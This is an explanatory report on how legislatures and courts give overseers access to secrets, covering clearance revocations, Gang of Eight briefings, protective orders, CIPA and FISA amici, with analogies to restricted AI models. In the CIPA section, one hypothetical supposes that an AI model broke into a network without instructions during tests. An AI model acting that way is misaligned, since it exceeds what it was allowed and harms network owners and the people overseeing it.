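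If Zaid wins, it will be with unusually good evidence, since the president named him in a public document and the agencies skipped their normal procedures. An agency that merely delays a clearance leaves much less evidence to show a judge. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against a former Department of Homeland Security employee who alleged that the department had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges corrected the lower court on one point: Egan limits what a court may review in such a case but does not take away its jurisdiction.

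### When the people who lose clearances work for Congress

On August 19, 2025, Gabbard ordered the revocation of clearances for 37 current and former officials. At least two of them were working for Congress at the time, as House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) pointed out in a letter to her. Reader Supported News' *Tulsi Gabbard Did Not Alert White House Before Revoking 37 Security Clearances* identified them as Maher Bitar, who advised Senator Adam Schiff on national security, and Thomas West, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

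Gabbard accused the 37 of some or all of a list of faults, such as politicizing intelligence and failing to protect classified information. Her aide Alexa Henning told reporters that people who "politicize and weaponize intelligence for partisan purposes" should not hold clearances, according to The Spokesman-Review. If Gabbard had evidence that a Senate aide mishandled secrets, she could fairly revoke his clearance despite his job. But she gave the same list of charges for everyone, so an outsider cannot tell which of them she thought applied to Bitar or West. Trump had also long targeted Schiff, who had led the House Intelligence Committee and played a large part in Trump's first impeachment.

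The committee's Democrats asked what evidence supported each revocation, who had directed the investigation, and whether the 37 had received notice and a chance to appeal. They also complained that the list included the officer leading the NSA's work on artificial intelligence. Committees rely on agency specialists for briefings, so Congress can lose expertise when an agency removes those specialists as well as when it removes an aide.

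Gabbard reportedly acted without telling the White House, and officials there worried afterward about a fight over the separation of powers. That suggests a single agency head can interfere with a senator's office without anyone else's approval.

### Telling only a few leaders

The executive can also reduce the number of legislators who hear about a program without changing anyone's clearance. It normally reports intelligence activities to the full House and Senate intelligence committees. But a statute sometimes lets the president notify only the "Gang of Eight" about covert actions, which are secret operations abroad that the United States does not intend to acknowledge. The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

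A smaller group, the "Four Corners," hears about some other sensitive intelligence activities. It consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. No statute creates this group, but the Congressional Research Service notes that briefing it can in some cases satisfy the legal duty to keep Congress informed. In 2026, the NSA director briefed two of the four, the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

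In 2003 the Bush administration briefed a few congressional leaders on a warrantless surveillance program. Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney." Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The administration could say that it had informed Congress, but Rockefeller could do little except record his doubts. A legislator told in the same way that an AI model had passed a secret threshold for hacking ability would face an even more technical question, perhaps with no one to consult.

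The executive has reasons for keeping the group small. An operation may have to begin before two committees can meet. So few people may know about a source that any extra reader could expose the source. Presidents and their aides have long argued that Congress leaks, and each additional person who knows a secret adds some risk.

These reasons justify less than the executive has sometimes claimed. Urgency justifies a delay of days, but not months of silence after an operation has started. Danger to a source is a reason to withhold names and details, which the committee often doesn't need to judge a program. Legislators may leak, but so does the executive, which makes it hard to justify excluding Congress alone. In 1987 Oliver North, the White House aide at the center of the Iran-Contra affair, defended hiding operations from Congress by citing leaks about the interception of the Achille Lauro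 hijackers. Newsweek then revealed that North had been a source for its story. Letting each leader bring one cleared specialist would add at most eight people, which seems worthwhile for advice on whether a program is legal or works.

### Does accepting access silence the overseer?

Canada has had a dispute over the opposite problem, a legislator refusing access he could have. In June 2024 the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), a group of legislators with clearances, published a censored report on foreign interference. It alleged that some parliamentarians, whom it did not name publicly, had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign states. Party leaders could read the full version if they obtained a clearance. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader of the opposition, refused to apply, saying the secrecy rules would stop him from speaking freely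 and holding the government to account.

Other leaders accepted security clearances. Elizabeth May of the Greens read the classified report and said she was relieved and had no worries about her fellow members of the House of Commons. Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats read it and said he was more alarmed than before. Both could give a general verdict, which counts against the idea that a clearance means total silence. But neither could publish the passages behind their verdict, so voters could not tell who was right.

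Poilievre's complaint has some merit. A legislator who has never seen a secret can repeat a newspaper's allegations and press ministers about them, while one who has seen it must worry that the same questions will confirm something classified. But refusing to read the material also has serious drawbacks. Poilievre could not learn from the report whether it implicated members of his own party, so he could not act on it. Refusing also makes it easier for a government to dismiss an opponent's questions as uninformed. For most oversight, reading the material and accepting some limits on speech seems better, provided that the limits cover the secret itself and not the whole subject.

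Members of NSICOP accept much stricter limits than party leaders do. Legislators can normally say what they like in Parliament without being prosecuted, but under the 2017 law that created the committee, its members cannot use this immunity as a defense if charged with disclosing its secrets, and they could go to prison for up to 14 years. The government also appoints the members on the prime minister's recommendation and can remove them, and the prime minister can have classified material removed from their reports before publication.

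Ryan Alford, a law professor, challenged the loss of immunity. In 2022 an Ontario court agreed with him that Parliament could remove the immunity only by amending the constitution, not by ordinary statute. The Ontario Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2024, holding that Parliament's constitutional power to define its own privileges includes the power to limit them. The Supreme Court of Canada, which agreed to hear Alford's appeal, will make the final decision.

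Members of the US Congress are in a stronger position, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. Their chamber can still discipline them for disclosing secrets. The Canadian dispute suggests settling in advance what overseers with access to restricted AI may say publicly, because a committee would gain very little from testing a model if it could not report that the developer had exaggerated the danger.

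### Limiting the gatekeeper's power

Congress could decide whether to clear its own staff. Executive investigators would still check an aide's finances and foreign contacts, since they have the databases, but an office answering to the House or Senate would make the final decision. Germany already separates these tasks. The public body that wants to give someone sensitive work decides whether to clear them, after the domestic intelligence service runs checks and gives its opinion. The Bundestag's administration can therefore decide for its own employees.

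Such an office would have made it harder for Gabbard to remove two Senate aides, but an agency could still refuse to give documents to an aide it considered untrustworthy, and it would still decide who had a need to know. The office would also need protection from the majority party, which could otherwise use it to exclude the minority's aides. A panel with equal numbers from both parties, which could revoke a clearance only with a vote from each side, would reduce that danger, but it would sometimes deadlock over aides who should lose access.

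A more modest reform would require reasons and an appeal. Under Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, most people who lose eligibility are already entitled to a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel. But agency heads can bypass parts of this procedure by certifying that following them would harm national security, and a president can ignore or rewrite a predecessor's order. Warner (2025), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman On Director Gabbard’s Abuse and Politicization*, said he had introduced a bipartisan bill to ban political revocations and base clearance decisions only on established criteria. A statute would be harder to evade than an executive order, and would give a court the specific instruction from Congress mentioned in Egan.

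An appeal is most useful if the aide keeps some access until it ends. Otherwise the inquiry can end before the aide regains access, even if the agency loses every appeal. Continued access may be too risky where the government has evidence of spying, but in other cases Congress could let the aide keep using material they have already seen, or require the agency to clear a replacement quickly.

Fixed terms would address the same problem. An aide's access could last for a full two-year Congress, and the executive could end it early only for a specific, documented security reason. Congress has already set a deadline for reviewing one form of executive secrecy. Under a 2010 law, a president who tells only the Gang of Eight about a covert action must explain why in writing. After 180 days, the president must either give the full intelligence committees access or explain in writing why the limits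 are still necessary. This is a weak check because the president can keep renewing the restriction, but each renewal has to be justified again.

Terms guaranteeing overseers notice, reasons and a minimum period of access may be easier to write for a commercial AI model than for state secrets. Mythos is not classified, so Egan does not obviously apply to decisions about who may use it, and Congress could require these terms by statute or contract. The law would have to bind the executive as well as the developer, because the June 2026 export-control directive led Anthropic to cut off every user within hours, regardless of its contracts.

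## How do court protective orders let opponents examine each other's secrets?

American courts regularly make companies show unclassified secrets to their opponents, on terms that a judge sets and enforces. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant information from the other through a process called discovery, and neither can refuse just because the information is confidential. Robins Kaplan's *Source-code discovery in patent infringement cases* (2012) notes that a company may even have to disclose its source code, the human-readable text of its software. But the side that must disclose material, called the producing party, can ask for a protective order to limit who sees it.

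### What the judge must find

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c) lets a court restrict the disclosure of discovery material if the side that wants secrecy shows "good cause." *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a Federal Judicial Center guide for judges, says that side must show specifically that disclosure would cause "a clearly defined and serious injury." General warnings of harm are not enough. Without an order, a party may share what it learns in discovery with anyone, including reporters, and the First Amendment partly protects that freedom.

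No judge can examine every document in a large case in advance, so courts often issue a blanket protective order. The producing party marks its own documents confidential, in good faith, and each mark stands until someone challenges it. The document then stays confidential only if the court finds good cause to protect it. The two sides often draft the order together, but it isn't a court order until the judge issues it.

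Protective orders cover evidence exchanged before trial. The public has a strong presumptive right to see evidence that a court admits at trial or uses to decide the merits, and a party needs a separate ruling to file a protected document under seal.

### Who may read what

The best-known template is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, which also covers trade secrets and other highly sensitive material. It has two levels of protection and an optional third for source code, while the court's simpler version for ordinary cases has only one. In IPWatchdog's *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (2026), Bob Zeidman, an expert witness in software cases, called the stricter template "a de facto standard" for such cases around the country.

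| Level | What it covers | Who on the receiving side may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Anything that qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c) | Outside lawyers, experts, and those officers, employees and in-house lawyers who reasonably need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Extremely sensitive material that would create a substantial risk of serious harm in an opponent's hands | Outside lawyers, vetted experts and, if the parties choose, named in-house lawyers who take no part in competitive decisions |
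| Source code | Code, and designs or formulas that describe in detail how a product works | Outside lawyers and vetted experts |

Judges, their staff and court reporters may also read material at every level, as may a document's author and anyone who already had it.

At the attorneys' eyes only level, a company's outside lawyers can read its opponent's secrets, but the company's own staff cannot. Outside lawyers set no prices, while an executive who has read a rival's prices cannot forget them when setting their own. The restriction means that the client may be unable to read the most important evidence in its own case, and its engineers, who might understand that evidence best, cannot explain it to the lawyers.

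Experts, vendors and law-firm employees must sign an undertaking before they read any protected material. They declare under penalty of perjury that they have read the order and will obey it, and acknowledge that a breach could be punished as contempt of court. They also accept the court's authority over them even after the case ends. They may use the material only to pursue, defend or settle that lawsuit, so an expert who finds evidence of other wrongdoing cannot simply take it to a newspaper or a regulator.

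One optional clause makes all disclosure subject to export-control law, including disclosure to foreign nationals inside the United States. A protective order with that clause would not have exempted a foreign expert from the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable.

### How an expert gets in

Before its expert can see attorneys'-eyes-only material or source code, a party must send the other side the expert's name, city, résumé and current employer. It must also list everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field over the past five years, and every case in which the expert testified during that time. If the other side does not object in writing within 14 days, the expert may see the material.

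If one side objects to the other's expert, the two sides have seven days to discuss the objection. The side that wants to use the expert can then ask the judge for permission, but the objecting side must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert.

If nobody objects, an expert gets access to the confidential material after two weeks, while a security clearance usually takes months. The check is also much narrower, because the opponent, who has a strong motive to find a conflict of interest, looks only at the expert's work history.

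The template's definition of an expert excludes past and current employees of the parties and their competitors. That could be a serious problem in a case about advanced AI, because many of the people who know how to test leading models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. The parties or the judge would probably have to relax the definition.

### Reading source code

The producing party puts its code on a secured computer that has no connection to the internet or to other computers, in a secured room. The room is usually at the office of the producing party's lawyers and opens during business hours. Reviewers may search the code but may not copy any of it onto a device. The producing party may watch them, but only to check that they are not recording, copying or transmitting the code.

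Reviewers can ask for paper copies of limited portions of the code that they reasonably need for court filings, expert reports, depositions or trial. They may not print code just to read it elsewhere. They must keep the printouts locked up and may not scan them. The receiving party must also keep a record of everyone who has inspected any of the code. If a lawyer uses printed code in a deposition, the producing party collects the pages at the end of the day. The template has no separate rule for reviewers' own notes, so the parties often have to negotiate one.

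### After the case

Another optional clause, the prosecution bar, restricts readers' work on obtaining patents, which lawyers call prosecution. A lawyer who has read a rival's unreleased designs could write a client's patent claims to cover them, perhaps without realizing where the idea came from. Anyone who sees attorneys' eyes only material or source code therefore may not help draft or amend patents on the same subject. The bar starts when the person first gets access and ends two years after the case does. During that time, the person may still represent someone challenging a patent.

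After the case and any appeals end, the receiving party has 60 days to return or destroy the protected material and certify in writing that it kept no copies. Lawyers may keep an archive of court papers, transcripts, correspondence and their own work, even if these contain protected material. The duty of confidentiality continues until the party that marked the material or a court lifts it.

### Who has to persuade the judge

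Anyone, including someone outside the case, may challenge a confidentiality mark at any time by sending a written notice that identifies each disputed mark and gives reasons. The lawyers must then begin discussing the challenge within 14 days, by voice rather than by email. If they cannot agree, the side that wants secrecy must file a motion to keep the mark. The deadline is 21 days after the notice or 14 days after both sides accept that talks have failed, whichever comes first. If that side files nothing, it automatically loses the protection.

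Suppose an AI company in a patent case hands over a 40-page report on its internal tests and marks every page attorneys' eyes only. The opposing lawyer thinks 30 of the pages contain nothing sensitive and wants to show them to her client's engineers. She sends notice on March 1, so the lawyers must start talking by March 15. If they agree on March 5 that they are stuck, the company has until March 19 to file. If they keep talking until March 14, the 21-day limit applies and the deadline is March 22.

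If the company misses its deadline, the 30 pages lose their protection. If it files on time, it must persuade the judge that releasing those pages would cause specific and serious harm. Until the judge rules, the engineers still cannot read the pages, and the template sets no deadline for the ruling.

Under a protective order, the opposing lawyers usually already have the document and are arguing about who else may see it. If the judge is left unsure, the side that wants secrecy loses. Security clearances work in almost the opposite way, because doubts count against the applicant and *Egan* largely keeps courts from reviewing clearance decisions.

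The template reverses these roles in disputes about printing source code. If the producing party objects to the number of pages, the reviewer has to file the motion and persuade the judge.

Critics say the burden is lighter in practice than on paper. In *Petition for Rulemaking*, a litigant's request to the committee that drafts the federal civil rules, Gjovik (2026) argues that some judges apply the template by default. A party that opposes secrecy must then explain why the template should not apply, and the template's statement that "the parties agree" replaces a finding of good cause. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, complains that corporate defendants can mark nearly everything confidential and leave opponents little practical chance to object.

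Both critics have an interest in more openness, but the amount of material in large cases supports their criticism. The Zyprexa litigation, described below, involved more than 500,000 pages of confidential material. A lawyer who spent one minute on each page would need over four working years to decide which marks to challenge. The template prohibits indiscriminate marking and provides for sanctions, but someone has to read the pages to discover the abuse. The rules on burden work best for a challenger who already knows which few documents matter, as a committee interested in one model's test results might.

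### How far judges let companies tighten the terms

Companies often ask for more protection than the template gives. In EPL Holdings v. Apple, a 2013 patent case, the judge accepted several of Apple's additions. K&L Gates' case summary, *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, reports that the plaintiff's reviewers had to use an encrypted computer supplied by Apple, even for taking notes. They could not bring in phones or other recording devices, though Apple promised a landline. The judge kept the template's printing rules and refused to let the plaintiff make electronic copies of the code.

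Apple did worse the next year in Farstone v. Apple, before a different federal court in California. Apple wanted to limit printing to code "necessary" for court papers, while the plaintiff proposed "reasonably necessary." Apple also asked the judge to presume that any request above 30 pages was excessive, and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10 percent of the code, whichever was greater. According to K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc*, the judge rejected the numerical limits as arbitrary and adopted the plaintiff's printing terms in full.

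Judges in these cases seem more willing to approve limits on devices and copying than limits on how much evidence a reviewer may use. They also distinguish between reading software and changing it. In *Johnson et al v. Ford Motor Company*, a magistrate judge ordered Ford to provide read-only source code but did not require it to let the plaintiffs alter the code (Eifert, 2015).

Strict controls can also help the side that wants access. In a 2009 case, Facebook argued that producing all of its source code would do it "overwhelming" harm. According to Robins Kaplan, the judge disagreed, partly because only a few people could see the code, on a password-protected computer with no network connection.

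A company can demand restrictions that go too far. In *Computer Software-Related Litigation*, Loren and Johnson-Laird (2012) criticized the "overly-protective order." In *Source Code & Software Patents*, Andrew Schulman, who examines source code for litigants, lists some of the restrictions they discussed. Some orders allow only handwritten notes, forbid reviewers to study the code outside the review room, or have someone monitor them while they work there. Schulman adds that an examiner who wants to know whether code came from a public source may have to copy a long function name onto paper, walk down the hall and type it into a search engine. In some copyright cases, he writes, the two companies' programs are on separate computers, which makes them hard to compare directly.

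Schulman acknowledges good reasons for special treatment, such as keeping a rival's engineers away from real trade secrets, but he also suspects that some companies want the examination to be slow and expensive. Printing is also a problem, because a company that reviews each request for paper copies can see which parts of its code interest the other side.

Zeidman made a similar complaint in 2026 about the ban on network connections. One of his tools sends fragments of matching code to Google to check whether both companies took them from the same public source. He wrote that in one case the opposing lawyers persuaded a judge to exclude a code-comparison tool because it could reach the internet. By his account, the review computer had no connection, and the tools the lawyers allowed had the same ability. Zeidman earns his living with such tools, and the ban prevents accidents such as an examiner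 pasting secret code into a search box. Software that runs entirely inside the room may resolve part of this dispute. In a comment on Zeidman's article, Schulman reported using a small AI model on a single graphics card, with no outside service, to draft a comparison between a patent and a program's code.

### Apple's licenses reach Samsung

Protective orders depend on people obeying them, and one of the best-documented failures occurred during the patent litigation between Apple and Samsung. Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had an expert report containing the confidential terms of Apple's patent licenses with Nokia, Ericsson and other companies. The order allowed the firm's lawyers, but not Samsung's staff, to read those terms.

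According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014), a junior associate working late in March 2012 failed to black out all of the license terms in the report. The firm put the report on a file server and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for downloading it. Over 200 unauthorized people received it. In December the associate noticed the mistake and told a senior colleague and a partner. The senior colleague asked one Samsung lawyer to delete his copy, but two weeks later forwarded him an email chain showing exactly where the secrets were in the old version.

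Quinn Emanuel did not tell Apple or Nokia about the leak, although the protective order required immediate notice. Nokia said it found out in June 2013, when a Samsung executive recited the terms of Nokia's license with Apple during a negotiation and remarked that "all information leaks." The executive said he had estimated the figure from public information and had only pretended to be certain.

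Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal reviewed more than 20,000 pages of evidence. He found Samsung's explanations for how it knew the Nokia terms "shaky," but was not persuaded that it had used the report in its negotiations. He imposed sanctions because Samsung and its lawyers had let the report spread so widely and because Quinn Emanuel had kept quiet after discovering the problem. He regarded the original slip as an ordinary mistake and did not punish it.

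Grewal gave the firm 14 days to ensure that Samsung had deleted every copy, and required Samsung's lawyers to get Apple's approval for redactions for the rest of the litigation. He also ordered Quinn Emanuel to pay what Apple and Nokia had spent pursuing the breach. ABA Journal's *Samsung and Quinn Emanuel must pay $2M* reports a final bill of $1,145,027.95 to Nokia and $893,825.77 to Apple. The two companies had asked for far more, including a ten-year ban on the firm representing anyone against Nokia, but Grewal called most of their proposals "ludicrously overbroad."

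The payment covered the cost of investigating the leak, but not whatever the license terms were worth to a competitor. Samsung's negotiators could still remember what they had read after the files were deleted. It is also very hard to prove that someone used a number they should not have known, and Nokia might never have complained if the executive had kept quiet. A few months earlier, Grewal had written that such information stays confidential "because counsel and clients alike follow court orders" (quoted in Fortune, 2014).

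Courts also disagree about their power to punish a breach. Grewal relied on Rule 37, which lets judges penalize parties who disobey discovery orders, because the federal appeals court for the western states applies it to protective orders. The appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama does not. Gjovik points out in a petition that judges who cannot use Rule 37 must rely on their inherent powers, which generally reach only bad faith or willful disobedience. A law firm might then go unpunished for a careless leak like the one at Quinn Emanuel.

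### The Zyprexa documents reach the press

The second breach was deliberate. About 30,000 people sued Eli Lilly over Zyprexa, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, alleging that it had not properly warned them about obesity and diabetes. Lilly produced internal documents under a protective order, and the plaintiffs' lawyers shared them with an expert, David Egilman. According to Lilly's own *Proposed Findings of Fact*, Egilman first tried to sign the undertaking with exceptions and received the documents only after he signed the proper version.

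Egilman decided that the public should see Lilly's documents. He called Alex Berenson, a New York Times reporter, who suggested contacting James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2010). Gottstein used a barely related case to subpoena the documents. The protective order required Egilman to give Lilly a chance to contest any such subpoena, but he handed the documents over without doing so, as Reagan describes. Gottstein passed them to the press, and the Times ran a front-page story in December 2006. The documents allegedly showed that Lilly had played down the drug's side effects and promoted it for unapproved uses.

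In February 2007 Judge Jack Weinstein ordered the return of the documents and barred Gottstein, among others, from spreading them further. By then copies were all over the internet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represented someone who wanted to post links to the documents. Its *Judge Rescinds Injunction Against Wiki, Other Websites* reported that Weinstein declined to extend the ban to websites, writing that he was unlikely to be able to "effectively enforce an injunction against the Internet." An appeals court upheld the order against Gottstein in 2010. In a statement that day, Gottstein (2010) said he had acted properly but understood why the judges thought otherwise.

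Egilman settled with Lilly in September 2007. He admitted breaking the order and agreed to pay $100,000, which Lilly said it would give to charity, according to MM+M. He also signed a declaration that he had known there was "another side to the Zyprexa story." Eli Lilly (2007) announced that the settlement spared him possible civil and criminal sanctions. The courts and Lilly could recover money and copies of the documents from the people who broke the order, but they could not make the documents secret again.

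Many people would say that the documents should have been public. A 2007 FindLaw commentary argued that the protective order would let Lilly buy secrecy by settling, even for papers that contained no trade secrets. Egilman had signed a promise, however, and had lawful alternatives to breaking it. He could have urged the plaintiffs' lawyers to challenge the confidentiality marks, and newspapers can often get a judge's permission to challenge a protective order. But a newspaper that does not know what the documents contain has little basis for a challenge, and an expert bound by the order cannot tell it. If courts or committees use similar orders for restricted AI, they should give experts a quick way to bring an alarming finding to the judge or the committee, even when the lawyers who hired them would rather settle.

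## How do courts handle classified evidence?

Courts can remove a company's confidentiality marking from a document, but they cannot overrule the executive branch's decision to classify one, as Reagan (2013) explains in *Keeping Government Secrets*. This limit matters most in criminal cases, because the government both keeps the secrets and prosecutes. A defendant has a right to government information that could help prove innocence. Some defendants have also threatened to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the charges, a tactic known as graymail. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980 to deal with both problems. Under the act, the judge decides before trial which secrets the jury may hear, so the government can learn which secrets a trial would reveal and decide whether to continue the prosecution.

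### The steps under the 1980 act

After an indictment, either side can ask the judge to hold a conference to set a timetable. If prosecutors ask for a protective order for the classified material they hand over, the judge must issue one, whereas a company in a civil lawsuit has to show good cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), these orders often allow only people with security clearances to see the material, so defense lawyers generally need a clearance.

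Prosecutors can also ask to withhold material from the defense, and may do so *ex parte*, meaning that the judge reads the request but the defense does not. With the judge's permission, they can delete passages from a document, summarize it, or admit a fact it would tend to prove. They must still hand over whatever is relevant and helpful to the defense, but the judge may have to decide what would help without hearing from the defense lawyers. In 2012 a federal appeals court described its role in such a case as "in essence standby counsel for the defendants." Reagan notes that in the 2006 case of Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, the judge eased the problem by letting Libby's lawyers explain privately to him what the defense needed.

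A defendant who expects to reveal classified information must describe it in writing to the court and the prosecutors by the judge's deadline or, if the judge sets none, within the 30 days before trial. The description must be specific enough for the government to assess the damage disclosure would do, and the judge can exclude evidence it omits. Prosecutors therefore learn part of the defense case in advance.

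Prosecutors can ask for a hearing on whether classified information is relevant and admissible. The judge must rule in writing on each item, and holds the hearing in private if the Attorney General certifies that an open one could disclose secrets. Some courts apply the ordinary rules of evidence and ignore the classification, while others weigh the public interest in secrecy against the right to a defense. In 1990 a federal judge in Florida allowed an accused hijacker to use classified evidence in arguing that the hijacking was a CIA operation.

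If the judge admits an item, prosecutors can offer a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the item would tend to prove. The judge must accept a substitute that leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense." Muhammad Salah, accused in Chicago of helping to fund Hamas, said that Israeli secret police had tortured him into confessing. In 2006, instead of presenting classified evidence about interrogation methods, prosecutors admitted that the officers were authorized to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles. Salah's lawyers could still question the officers about how they had treated him. Similarly, if a defendant claimed that an AI model had broken into a network without instructions, prosecutors could withhold classified test results and admit that the model had done so in those tests.

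If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can file a sworn objection to disclosure. The judge must then forbid the defense to reveal the information and dismiss the indictment. If dismissal would not serve the interests of justice, the judge can instead choose a lesser remedy, such as dismissing some of the charges or deciding the affected issue against the government. The executive can therefore keep the information secret, but it risks losing the case. The act gives prosecutors, but not defendants, a right to appeal an adverse ruling immediately, and the trial waits for the result.

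### A prosecution that never reached a jury

In August 2005 a grand jury indicted Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, former lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, on charges of conspiring to pass national defense information to people not authorized to have it. Both sides expected classified documents to be central to the trial.

Prosecutors wanted to use the silent witness rule extensively. The judge, jury, lawyers and witnesses would have the classified documents in front of them, but witnesses would speak in code, calling people X, Y and Z and countries A, B and C, so that the public could not follow. In 2007 Judge T. S. Ellis refused, ruling that this would impair the defendants' ability to defend themselves and their right to a public trial. Later that year, he ruled that he would approve the method only if prosecutors had an overriding reason for secrecy, closed no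 more of the trial than necessary and had no reasonable alternative. The defendants also had to be able to defend themselves about as well as they could with full disclosure.

Ellis also examined the redactions that prosecutors proposed as substitutes for full documents. He accepted some but found that others would weaken the defense, and ordered different substitutes over the government's objection. Prosecutors appealed before trial, and in 2009 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, found that Ellis had not abused his discretion.

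That May, prosecutors dropped the charges, citing the classified information that a trial would reveal and rulings on criminal intent that had made the case harder to prove. The act had worked as Congress intended, because the government learned what a trial would disclose before a jury heard any secrets. But the two men had spent almost four years under indictment. In a dispute over an AI model, the developer might replace the model several times in that period.

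### Who needs a clearance, and who keeps the papers

Federal judges with life tenure don't need clearance and are automatically entitled to the classified information that a case requires. Requiring background investigations of judges, as of members of Congress, would let the executive branch screen people who check its work. Jurors don't need clearance either, though a judge may caution them not to repeat what they learn.

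Magistrate judges, who serve fixed terms, need security clearances, as do law clerks and court reporters. In 1990 an appeals court rejected the argument that executive-branch investigations of court staff violate the separation of powers. If a clearance takes too long, the government can temporarily lend the court its own cleared employees. This avoids delay, but the judge then relies on staff from the branch that is prosecuting the case.

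The executive also decides whether defense lawyers get clearances. When a lawyer has not obtained one, courts have appointed another lawyer who has. A defendant can therefore lose a chosen lawyer because of a decision by the opposing side, which is one of the harms Judge Ali identified in Mark Zaid's lawsuit.

In every criminal case that may involve classified information, the court appoints a classified information security officer from the Litigation Security Group, a small Justice Department office. The officer helps staff and lawyers get clearances, certifies that the hearing location is secure, and keeps an inventory of the classified material the court receives or sends. Defense lawyers file anything that might contain classified information with the officer, who checks it with the agency concerned before the unclassified parts become public. The officer must report any actual or attempted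 security violation to the court and the Justice Department.

The officer assists the court but works for the same department as the prosecutors. An officer with similar duties could manage accounts and access logs for restricted AI. Overseers would have more reason to trust that officer if he or she worked for neither the developer nor the agency under investigation.

### Lawyers who may not tell their clients

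Courts have sometimes barred cleared defense lawyers from sharing classified evidence with their clients, but there is a limit to this in criminal trials. In 2008, the Fourth Circuit ruled that a judge should not have let a jury see a small amount of classified information that the defendant could not see, though it upheld his conviction.

Prisoners at Guantánamo Bay had less protection because they were not on trial. They were asking federal judges to decide whether their detention was lawful, in habeas corpus proceedings, which have no jury. A protective order of September 2008 covered most of their cases. Their lawyers needed security clearances and read the classified evidence at a secure facility near Washington. Lawyers could not share classified information with a client unless it had come from that client, so clients otherwise saw only an unclassified version of the government's case.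 Clearance did not guarantee access to every document. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington said that a judge could order the government to show classified information to cleared counsel only if the information was material, counsel needed it for a meaningful review and no alternative would do.

These lawyers could still meet their clients after reading the secret evidence. If a lawyer had read that an informer placed a client at a training camp in October 2001, the lawyer could ask him to describe that whole autumn. The answer might help, but the client would not know which week mattered or whose account he had to rebut.

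### Advisers to a court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps and searches of suspected spies, terrorists and other intelligence targets. It normally hears only from the government, because a target who knew about a wiretap would stop using the phone. In 2015 Congress gave the court a panel of cleared outside advisers called *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. These part-time lawyers do not represent the target, but Chin, in the Yale Law Journal, describes the hope that they would challenge the government's positions and represent Americans' civil liberties.

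Ten people are on the court's current list, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, including two lawyers added in February 2026. Four are technologists, including a specialist in digital forensics, so the court can already call on cleared outside experts who understand software.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must appoint an amicus when an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate. The judges decide what counts as novel. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported seven appointments of five people in 2024, when the court received 352 applications. That is about one for every 50 applications, but many applications probably raise no new legal question. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study of five years of declassified decisions, gives a better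 reason for concern. It calls the record "mixed at best" because the court appointed nobody in several cases that seemed to raise new questions.

Judges also challenge government applications when no amicus is involved. In 2024, they modified or at least partly refused 26 percent of the proposed surveillance and search applications they decided, according to the Administrative Office. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that the share was 39 percent in 2025, including three applications refused completely.

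Section 702 of the surveillance law let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, under certifications that the court reviewed about once a year. In April 2024 Congress required the court to appoint an amicus for those reviews too, unless it found that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The 2024 law also gave certain members of Congress and their staff access to the court's proceedings, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) notes in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

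Section 702 then lapsed on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on November 20 that Congress had not renewed the section and that existing orders allowed collection until March 17, 2027. The duty to appoint amici for novel legal questions is in a separate part of the statute, so it should survive. But the 2024 duty applies to Section 702 certifications, and there will be no new ones unless Congress restores the section.

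### Special advocates in the United Kingdom

British courts can hold closed hearings in which the government relies on secret evidence without showing it to the other side. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended this practice to ordinary civil claims, including claims against the government. A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, attends the closed hearing to argue for the excluded party.

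A special advocate can talk freely with the party and their usual lawyers until the government hands over the secret material. After that, court rules forbid the advocate to discuss the case with them without the judge's permission, and the government can object to the proposed message. The party can still write to the advocate, who may acknowledge the letter but not answer it. A Guantánamo lawyer could keep asking general questions, but a special advocate usually has to rely on whatever the client thought to mention before the advocate saw the file.

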